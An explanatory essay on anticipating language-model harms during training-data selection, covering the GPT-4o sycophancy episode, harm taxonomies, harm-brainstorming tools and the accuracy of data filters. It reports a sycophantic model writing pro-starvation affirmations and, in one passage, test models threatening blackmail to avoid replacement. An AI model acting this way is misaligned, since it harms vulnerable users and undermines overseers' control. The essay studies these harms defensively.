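# Foreseeing the harms of a language model when its training data is chosen

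## How training data is chosen and when a model's harms become visible

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents. Its developers decide which sources to include in that collection, what to remove, rewrite or label, and what to add or repeat. A data intervention is any change they make to the collection in order to change the model. Developers make most of these decisions before they have a model to test, but the harms they would like to prevent appear much later. These harms include misuse, where a person uses the model to do damage, and harmful behaviour by the model itself.

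An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, shows how late such behaviour can surface. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays Bloomberg reporting that one user, feigning an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

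The problem came from post-training, the later training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its shorter account earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

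OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before launch, and so did an A/B test, which tries a new version on a small number of users and compares their reactions. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B results instead. By Sunday 27 April, it could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete roughly five days after the rollout began.

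This fault was relatively easy to undo because it came from post-training and OpenAI still had an earlier version to restore. If the fault had come from the web text on which GPT-4o was first trained, both versions would probably have had it, and going back one update would not have fixed it.

### From web pages to a training mixture

Two technical reports describe in detail how raw data becomes a finished model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model. Anyone can download Beam's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), so its maker cannot recall it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and gives the time each stage took.

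Developers first collect data and decide which sources to admit. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added source code and scanned documents. Developers can inspect the documents, but only in samples, because there are too many to read. Fixing a mistake found at this point takes little more than some reprocessing.

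The next step was to remove duplicates. Exact copies made up more than half of the collection, and removing them left 97 billion documents. A second pass for near-copies cut the English and technical part of the web data from 111 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to about 53 trillion. Reflection counts deduplication among its safety measures because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data.

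Filters then remove more of the data. A filter is a rule or classifier that scores documents and discards those above a chosen threshold. Simple rules about features such as document length cut Reflection's 53 trillion tokens to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers halved that to 9.7 trillion. Less than a tenth of the tokens in this part of the web data got through. Developers can check at this stage which documents are removed and which are kept. Reflection did, and found that a commonly used set of quality rules, presumably not designed to exclude mathematics, would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the web mathematics, code and science it wanted to keep.

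Reflection's safety filtering was more modest. It removed "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data, and left detectors for individual harms to future work. Any such filter removes some harmless documents and misses some harmful ones, but a developer can adjust the threshold and rerun the filter before training starts.

The last decision before training is how much weight to give each source in the mixture. Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens but trained on 23.8 trillion, because it repeated the parts it valued. On average, the model trained on the code 2.3 times and the English web text 1.5 times, but it made less than one full pass through the non-English web text. Code and English web text each made up about 35 per cent of the mixture, and science and mathematics together made up 24 per cent.

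At this stage, some of the evidence comes from a trained model for the first time, though a small one. Reflection tried its data changes on models of increasing size, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), before training the full model with 23 billion. It accepted a change if models reached the same prediction error with reliably less computation, without harm to stability or other test scores. This is mainly a test of efficiency, and it would not detect a readiness to flatter people. A small model's failure at a task is also weak evidence about a large one, since, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, models at this scale can score no better than chance on some tasks.

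### The training run, and the price of finding out late

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the text of the whole mixture. Changing the data after pretraining begins is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining and the short stages attached to it took about 47 of those days. These figures cover one run of a recipe that the team had already worked out on smaller models, and exclude that earlier research.

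During a training run, developers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and they can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. These tests can show that the model has picked up a particular piece of knowledge, if someone has a test for it. They are a much poorer guide to how the eventual assistant will treat a person in distress, because the model has not yet been trained as an assistant. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that bad data curation may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch, though they cite no instance of this.

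A milder version happened to Marin, a project that trains its models in public and reports what went wrong. The problem arose in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. Marin's first midtraining run for a 32-billion-parameter model used 1.07 trillion tokens. The model did well overall, but on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison under the standard prompt. The team traced this to GSM8K test questions that had slipped into the mathematics data. These copies used a different format, and the model then did poorly with the standard one, although training on test questions should raise a score. The team had changed its processing code to drop the file with those questions, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the old data.

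Marin discarded the stage and reran it from the last pretraining checkpoint, with cleaner mathematics data and a fix to how it shuffled documents. The discarded run used about a sixth as many tokens as went into the final model. The fault affected quality and hurt nobody, and it was discovered because a well-known benchmark happened to be sensitive to it. A harmful tendency that no benchmark tested for could have gone unnoticed.

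Developers choose more data for post-training: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with rewards. At this stage they can measure how the assistant behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests, and they often have time to try again. Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days in total, and Ettinger and colleagues routinely ran each stage several times with different settings. This speed is a large part of the case for correcting behaviour after pretraining, but post-training is not always so quick. Beam's main reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 processors for four weeks, whereas its pretraining took slightly less than four weeks on 6,144 processors of the same type. Repeating that run would therefore take more compute than repeating the pretraining.

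After release, evidence of harm comes from real use, and it can still take months to reach the people who choose the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-measured example, a trivial one in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins habitually. A check in November 2025 found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not look alarming. OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger jump with GPT-5.4. It had trained a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, with a reward that tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

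By then the habit had also spread to answers given without that personality. Many examples containing goblins and gremlins were in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5 (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), and OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it understood what was wrong with the earlier models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to restrain the habit in GPT-5.5. The same delay would be serious if the habit were harmful.

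OpenAI could still change how it served that model. Developers lose even this form of correction when they release a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people already have.

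### What developers cannot know when they choose the data

This feedback is slow because the people choosing the data don't yet know what the model will learn from the text, how later training will change it, which products it will go into, or who will use it.

The harms of a language model are hard to foresee when its training data is chosen, partly because of a gap in the science. Casper and colleagues describe the relation between the content of training data and the abilities that emerge from it as unclear. Models can infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and no theory predicts the results in practice for the most advanced systems. Reading a document is therefore not enough to tell what a model will learn from it.

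A model can acquire both capabilities and propensities. A capability is what a model knows or is able to do, whether or not it tends to use it. For example, Beam answered 48.5 per cent of the questions correctly on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A score of 33 per cent on this test already beats the median expert, but Reflection cautions that answering such questions does not establish that a model can carry someone through a laboratory procedure. A propensity is how a model tends to behave when it could behave otherwise, such as Beam's tendency to refuse or redirect harmful requests, which it did 88.9 per cent of the time in Reflection's own tests. Refusing a request does not remove the underlying knowledge. The GPT-4o update made the model readier to flatter, but probably taught it little that it could not do before.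 A developer who removes documents therefore needs to know whether the removal is supposed to change a capability or a propensity.

Later training can raise a propensity and then partly lower it again. During reinforcement learning, the version of Beam that Reflection trained for safety improved its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent. When Reflection then merged this model with one it had trained for general ability, refusals fell by 4.4 per cent and compliance with harmless requests recovered by 9.9 per cent. The pretraining data was the same throughout, and whoever selected it could hardly have forecast the final figures, which depended on later rewards and merging steps.

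Harms are also harder to foresee because one pretrained model usually serves several products. Ettinger and colleagues made three versions of the Olmo 3 base model: one that reasons at length, one for quick chat and for calling other software, and one for research on reinforcement learning. A flaw that is a nuisance in chat could do real damage once the model can operate other programs. A product's features can also make a flaw worse. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations increased the sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

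A model's harms also depend on who uses it and how. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, and one of the biggest lessons OpenAI drew was how many of them had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made such use a primary focus. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the people who chose its original training text did so before this use had become common. The users of an open-weight model also include people who retrain it, some of them to undo its maker's precautions. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

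## Listing possible harms before the model exists

A filter can remove only the kinds of document that someone has decided to look for. Reflection screened for only two kinds of harmful material, so any other kind went into Beam's mixture unless a quality rule happened to catch it. The people choosing the data therefore need a list of possible harms before they have a model that could do any of them. There is no settled view of what belongs on that list. Deng, Cheng and colleagues noted in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, that researchers had not agreed on what "harmful" means.

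### Taxonomies and threat models

The usual starting point is a taxonomy, a list of harms grouped by kind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas. The researchers, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, compiled the list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021 from work in several academic disciplines, civil-society analyses, news reports and their own experience. They marked each risk as "observed" if it had already happened, or "anticipated" if they expected it but lacked evidence.

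| Risk area | Examples | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, slurs, poor performance in some languages | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards (harm from true information) | Leaking or inferring private facts | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | Wrong medical or legal advice | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | Scams, disinformation, malicious code, censorship | 0 | 4 |
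| Human-computer interaction harms | Users trusting a chatbot too much or confiding in it | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Lost jobs, energy use, unequal access | 2 | 2 |

Almost half the list was forecast, including every malicious use.

For someone choosing data, the explanations of how each harm arises are more useful than the headings. Models repeat stereotypes and leak addresses because the training text contains them, and a developer can search for both. Removing false documents would reduce misinformation but not eliminate it, because a model can recombine true statements into false ones. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model trained only on true sentences, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". They also warn that the best place to address a harm is not always where it originates,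 since later fixes can be easier.

Later lists have added to this one. Deng and colleagues include a heading for AI agents, systems in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions itself. Their example is ChaosGPT, a program that someone instructed to eradicate humanity. But the 2021 categories are still in use. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model propose risks for a planned AI system and assign each to one of DeepMind's six categories. The instructions sensibly require detail, such as "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" rather than "Creates bias in the system". They also leave no obvious place for a harm that fits none of the six.

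A heading like "malicious uses" is too broad to filter for. A threat model narrows it by tracing the steps from a particular actor to a particular injury and specifying, for each step, what the actor lacks and whether the model would supply it. Weidinger and colleagues discuss email scams this way. Sending the first message already takes little effort. Most of the work begins when a victim replies and a person has to take over, so a model helps the fraudster most if it can keep up the conversation.

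That analysis can show a developer whether a harm depends on particular training documents. The fraudster needs to write warm, believable personal messages, and a model can learn to do that from any large body of ordinary correspondence, so removing scam documents would not prevent the harm. Other harms can be traced to recognisable pages. The training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included online discussions of computer code, which may describe security flaws that nobody has fixed. A developer could at least find those discussions and decide what to do with them.

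### Exercises in imagining harms

Developers can also use structured exercises to think of harms that aren't on a list. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes many checklists and impact-assessment forms for this purpose, including one from Microsoft. There is much less evidence on whether they work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three such forms for an imaginary video chatbot, found that earlier empirical evaluation was limited. Two newer tools, AHA! and Farsight, have had more thorough tests.

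The tool *AHA!* starts with a short description of an AI system and a list of ways it might fail. A language model suggests people the system could affect, and the tool pairs each person with each failure to make a short unfinished story. In a hiring system, for example, the reader imagines being an applicant the system has wrongly rejected, and completes a sentence about how that might hurt them. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tried the tool on five systems, for hiring, lending, content moderation, monitoring of workplace messages and medical diagnosis. They gave the stories to 98 crowd workers in North America and to GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and collected 4,113 answers.

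The researchers then read the answers and judged whether each made sense, described an actual harm and was relevant to the system. Only 7 per cent failed. The crowd and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms, but the harms differed, so combining them gave a more varied list. For the system that monitored workplace messages, each source alone produced about 14 types of harm per affected person, and the two together produced 19. Some of that gain probably came from having twice as many answers.

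Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people who worked on or studied responsible AI, seven of them at one large technology company. The interviewees found harms in the tool's output that they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that the tool replaces the problem of thinking up harms with that of reading through thousands of them.

Farsight works inside the software that people use to write prompts for a new application. It shows news reports about related AI incidents and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Participants first had ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then did the same for a classifier of toxic text, and each used one of Farsight, a simpler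 version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's method with a taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

People who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and those who used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference. Most people had begun with technical failures, such as a wrong summary, but after using the tools, more of them began with who would use the feature and for what.

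It is harder to tell whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. Average scores did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed, reaching only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy could easily miss a real change in quality. A developer would most like to know whether any of the harms later happened, and neither evaluation measured this.

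Both tools also need a description of an application, and people choosing pretraining data may not have one. Participants in the Farsight study said that the hardest part was imagining how people would use a feature, even with the prompt in front of them. Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue that it is difficult to say whom a language model will affect early in its development, when no product or user group exists. A developer can invent several products and run the exercise on each, but the answers will only be as good as those guesses.

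Other methods draw on outside evidence or people. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which extracts undesirable consequences of technology from online articles so that researchers can learn from problems they didn't know about. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues propose surveying the public about future uses of AI and their harms and benefits, arguing that a small group of people now makes most of the decisions. If a developer relies on a language model to suggest harms, the biases in that model's own training data may carry over into its suggestions, as *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) points out.

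### What a developer would need to know

Some harms are visible in a single document. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a developer can easily see that a bank account number shouldn't be there. Slurs are harder to identify. "Queer" was widely considered a slur before LGBT+ people reclaimed it, and automatic toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African American English. Some stereotypes can be found only by counting across many sentences. For example, a model might use passive verbs more often for women than for men, though each sentence may look fine on its own.

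Harms that need a malicious user are harder to foresee, because the training text doesn't show what the user wants or can already do without help. An explanation of a software flaw helps engineers fix it, but it also helps intruders exploit it. In 2021 researchers still disagreed about whether language models would make disinformation cheaper, since some expected hiring people to write it to cost less.

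In other cases the harm depends on the product, and the training text could be identical for a harmless product and a harmful one. In one of Weidinger and colleagues' invented exchanges, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how they are feeling today. That is a pleasant question from a recipe app, but it could harm the user if the company stores the answers and uses them to work out when someone is easiest to influence.

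Some harms come from what is missing from the training data, and a developer cannot find these by reading the documents in it. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Javanese. It has more than 80 million speakers, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. A developer can spot such a gap only by comparing the collection with something outside it, such as the number of speakers of each language. Filters meant to prevent harm can also make gaps worse. If a toxicity filter wrongly discards text in a dialect, the model will be less useful to the people who speak it.

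The hardest harms to foresee arise only when many people use a model over time. Weidinger and colleagues describe a loop in which a model favours certain phrases and social norms, people pick them up, and their writing then becomes training data for later models. No single answer needs to be harmful for this to happen. They also argue that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. To foresee that, a developer would need to know how people's habits will change in response to a product that doesn't exist yet.

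### The 2021 list in retrospect

The 2021 taxonomy anticipated some harms well. One was that models would help people write code for cyber attacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The taxonomy's entry fits this campaign, although it describes a coding assistant that gradually needs less human help, whereas here the model did most of the work.

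Weidinger and colleagues also foresaw that people would turn to chatbots for emotional support. In one of their examples, a user says they feel anxious and sad, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. Four years later, the GPT-4o update reached many people who were using ChatGPT for similar support. The harm was already on a public list, but nobody had turned it into a test.

The list was vaguer about sycophancy, the fault in that update. It doesn't include the risk that a model trained on approval may tell people whatever they want to hear, although several entries cover parts of it. Chatbots may agree with a user who voices a stereotype, and false information may make people more confident in opinions they had no good reason to hold. Users may also end up worse off if developers optimise a chatbot as they do video recommendations, which is quite close to what OpenAI did when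 it rewarded thumbs-up ratings. A tester working from the list would probably have checked whether the model agreed with bigots, but could have missed the case of a user who wanted encouragement not to eat.

Hazardous biology is another vague case. Some developers now filter it out of their pretraining data. In principle it comes under information hazards, but the examples in that area involve secrets, medical diagnoses and software flaws, and the entry on weapons is about computer code.

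The list most clearly lacks harms that a model does on its own initiative. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models in a simulated company with access to its email. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The test was artificial and no real person was blackmailed, but a developer of agents would want the possibility on the list. The list also has no entry for people who retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards, or for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw makes a model behave badly much more broadly.

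This comparison probably makes the list look better than it is. A category as wide as "malicious uses" was almost certain to cover some later harm, and it is easy to find the right sentence in a long document once the harm has occurred. A fairer test is whether a developer in 2021 could have used an entry to write a filter or an evaluation. The entries on leaked personal data and on chatbots posing as therapists pass this test, but the fragments about sycophancy mostly don't.

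### Knowing too little early and paying too much late

The philosopher David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of how people live and work, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. It applies well to training data, because changing the data costs much more once pretraining has begun.

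Collingridge argued that people should make decisions they can correct, so that mistakes do less harm, rather than rely on better forecasting. For someone choosing training data, that would mean keeping the documents a filter removes, saving copies of the model during training, and taking more care over a model whose weights will be public.

A further difficulty is that developers can predict a larger language model's overall performance quite accurately but not its particular abilities, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). As a developer adds computing power, data and parameters, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, but individual skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one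 with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent.

People can type anything into a language model, so its developer may not learn of an ability until a user tries it. Someone listing possible harms can therefore be confident that the next model will predict text better without knowing which of the listed harms it will make possible. This helps explain why "several years away" was an unreliable boundary in 2021.

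Companies sometimes respond that they can't anticipate everything. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, objects that this becomes an excuse for not looking at all. The objection seems right, because the entries on a list mostly work independently. A filter for home addresses protects the people who live there even if nobody has thought of sycophancy. An entry can also be useful without leading to a filter. Even a crude test for flattery would have given OpenAI a measurement to weigh against its good A/B results.

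A list can still do some damage if people treat it as complete. Several participants in the Farsight study described the taxonomy in the written guide as a "mental checklist". It gave them words for harms, but on average they found no more harms afterwards than before. As a modest precaution, people could write down their own ideas before they see the categories. Some professionals who reviewed AHA! suggested using that tool in the same way, as a second check.

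### One class of document in two products

Public pharmacology articles explain what a drug does, its usual dose, what it interacts with and what dose is dangerous. A filter that looked for encouragement to hurt people would find very little in them. Suppose a developer keeps these articles in the training data, and two companies build products on the finished model. One makes a reference tool for hospital pharmacists, and the other makes a companion app for the general public that remembers earlier conversations.

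The pharmacist benefits when the tool points out that two prescriptions interact badly. The main danger is a mistake. Even if the articles are accurate, the model could attach one drug's dose to another drug's name, just as it gave Leila the cat. A pharmacist may notice the first such error, but if the tool is nearly always right, they may have stopped checking by the time it makes the next one. If the articles contain few studies of a drug in children, the answers about children will also be poor, and nothing in the articles will make the gap obvious.

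The companion app could do a lot of good with the same information. Someone who has taken two cold remedies may learn from it that both contain the same painkiller and that they should get medical help. But a correct answer can also cause harm. If a person in despair asks how much of a drug would kill them, an accurate figure is about the worst possible reply. Weidinger and colleagues use a similar case, and note that a truthful answer misses the chance to recommend a suicide helpline. If someone with an eating disorder asks about appetite suppressants, a model that learned to be sycophantic in post-training adds encouragement to the facts it learned from the articles.

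A threat model for the app would include a user who wants to poison somebody. Reference books already contain the toxicity figures, so the developer has to ask what the model would add, such as advice about a particular victim. The app could also cause harm more slowly. If millions of people ask it about symptoms before they see a doctor, even a slight tendency to reassure them could delay treatment for many, though few of the conversations would look wrong on their own.

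If the developer removed the articles, the pharmacist would lose the interaction warnings, and the app would be worse at recognising an overdose and telling the user to get help. The developer can still use the list to write two tests for later, one that checks whether the model mixes up doses and one in which a distressed user asks about a lethal amount. If the developer serves the model itself, it can require each company to run the relevant test before launch. If it publishes the weights, it can publish the tests with them, but it has no practical way to ensure that anyone uses them.

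## Finding harmful documents in a large corpus

Once developers have named a harm, they have to find the documents a model could learn it from. A corpus like Reflection's is far too large for people to read, so developers need to score each document automatically and remove those that score above a threshold.

### Ways to score a document

A word list needs the least computation of any method. A program flags any document that contains a listed term, or measures how densely the terms occur. C4, a widely used collection of web text, was filtered with a list of mostly sexual words. A word list takes no account of how a page uses a word, so it can flag a medical article about suicide prevention for containing the term "self-harm" (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safer Pretraining*). It also misses harmful pages that avoid the listed words.

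A longer word list misses fewer harmful documents but flags more harmless ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used word patterns to find most references to AI systems. The patterns flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including many false matches. The researchers accepted these for the experiment but thought the method unsuitable for a production model.

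A developer can instead train a classifier on documents labelled harmful or harmless, then run it over the corpus. The simplest classifiers, such as FastText, use only words and short runs of words. Others use the whole passage, which helps with a word like "virus" that could belong to medicine or to computer security. These classifiers can be small. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built classifiers to find medical text. One with 65 million parameters, pretrained on educational web pages, slightly outperformed a general-purpose model six times its size.

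A classifier also learns the mistakes in its labels. Mendu and colleagues trained one, HarmFormer, on 253,000 web pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported a hateful or violent incident, and GPT-4o had trouble with the same kind of page.

GPT-4o had produced those labels from a prompt, which is a third way to score documents. The developer describes the harm in ordinary language and asks a large language model to judge each page. A prompt can explain distinctions that a word list can't, such as the difference between discussing suicide and encouraging it. But running a large model over billions of pages is very expensive, so developers often use it to label a sample and then train a small classifier on the results. A prompt that works well with one model may also work poorly with others. The prompt that found 79 per cent of toxic pages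 with GPT-4o found 23 per cent with Google's Gemma 2 and 3 per cent with a version of DeepSeek's R1.

A language model's loss is low on text it predicts well, so loss-based scoring can use it to show what a document resembles. In an early example, *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote "trigger phrases" that summed up the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American", and added each phrase after the opening of every document. If a model trained on unfiltered web text gave the phrase a high probability of coming next, they took the document to express similar views and removed it.

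This method needed a model with 1.5 billion parameters, because smaller ones did not reliably find the right documents. It also failed to distinguish discussing a subject from taking a side. For example, it removed a newspaper's house rules, which asked readers to keep their comments civil and free of hateful material. A later form of loss-based scoring compares an ordinary model with one specialised in harmful text, and flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better.

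Developers can combine these methods. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that takes the higher of two scores, so a harmful document gets through only if both methods miss it. The Deep Ignorance project, which removed hazardous biology from a model's training data, filtered in several stages.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter can keep a harmful document (a false negative) or remove a harmless one (a false positive). Recall is the share of all harmful documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Lowering the threshold for removal makes the filter remove more documents, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

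An example with illustrative numbers shows why precision is hard to achieve when harmful documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. The filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly removes one in every hundred harmless documents.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95,000 | 999,000 | 1,094,000 |
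| Kept | 5,000 | 98,901,000 | 98,906,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 100,000,000 |

Precision is 95,000 divided by 1,094,000, or about 9 per cent. More than ten harmless documents are removed for every harmful one. F1 is only 0.16.

If the developer had tested the same filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, precision would have been 99 per cent and F1 0.97. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because harmful documents are rare in the corpus. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor measure of how much harmless text a filter will discard. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent for even half of the removed documents to be harmful.

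A filter for dangerous biology makes most of its mistakes on biology. If its false positives make up only 1 per cent of a corpus, a developer with plenty of data can replace the lost volume, but the filter could still have removed a large share of the good pages on a narrow subject such as virology.

The 5,000 misses are harder to detect than the false positives. A developer who reads the removed documents will soon notice the false positives. To find the misses, the developer would have to read documents that the filter kept, and in this example only about one in 20,000 of those is harmful.

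Ngo and colleagues had eleven coworkers at their company, Cohere, read samples of the documents their filter proposed to remove and of those it proposed to keep. Of the documents it proposed to remove, 9.4 per cent were harmful, 83 per cent were harmless, and about 6 per cent explained or argued against harmful views. Of the documents it proposed to keep, only 0.66 per cent were harmful, but this group was much larger. If the filter removed the top-scoring tenth of documents, roughly two-fifths of all the harmful documents stayed in the data. If it removed less than that, the share was higher.

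Accuracy also depends on the harm. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages, chosen so that every type of harm was well represented. On these pages, GPT-4o with their prompt had 87 per cent precision and 79 per cent recall for toxic pages overall. Perspective API, a popular toxicity scorer, had 80 per cent precision but only 51 per cent recall. GPT-4o with the prompt had an F1 score of 0.88 for sexual content and 0.67 for hate and violence. For ideological harm, which includes misinformation, GPT-4o missed 43 per cent of the toxic pages.

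The researchers then used the prompt to estimate how much toxic text is in public datasets. Sexual material made up 2.2 per cent of pages in raw Common Crawl and 0.5 per cent in C4. It made up 0.9 per cent in FineWeb, another filtered web collection, so filtering had probably helped there too. But the share of pages that encouraged self-harm was higher in FineWeb (1.6 per cent) than in Common Crawl (0.9 per cent). Nearly all of the toxic self-harm pages concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, the sort of text that could have taught a model to celebrate hunger pangs. These estimates are rough, because the experts' set contained only 12 toxic self-harm pages, and 41 per cent of the pages that the prompt put in that category did not belong there.

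The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to miss harmful documents or to discard harmless ones. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Someone worried about a severe harm might choose a lower threshold, which raises recall but discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that a low threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier, and that filtering still worked well if they used enough computing power for pretraining.

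Rathi and Radford also reduced the losses by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. One of their examples is an article about growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions food poisoning from *E. coli*. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. A token filter can keep the article and either hide the medical words from the model or keep them as input without training the model to predict them. They trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens from the training data. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. However, it requires a label for every token, and these are harder to get than document labels.

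A developer can also get a misleadingly good result by using the same classifier to choose the training data and to divide the test data. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that pushes a model away from medical text, did this for some of its test data. If the classifier misses a branch of medicine, the model learns it and that part of the test misses it too. The researchers acknowledge this problem and also tested on outside collections, which partly address it.

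### Anthropic's experiment with real training runs

The most reliable way to evaluate a filter is to train a model on the data it leaves. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025). They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without making the model worse at ordinary science.

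The researchers first compared six classifiers. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and they prompted a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. A second version of this prompt had rules that covered a different aspect of the subject. The other three classifiers were loss-based scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a FastText classifier, and a list of names associated with these weapons.

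The researchers had no labeled documents on which to compare the classifiers, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model produced harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the model without the usual training to refuse produced harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The prompted classifier did best on this synthetic test set, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. The comparison left out the list of names, which the researchers had designed to catch only some of the harmful material.

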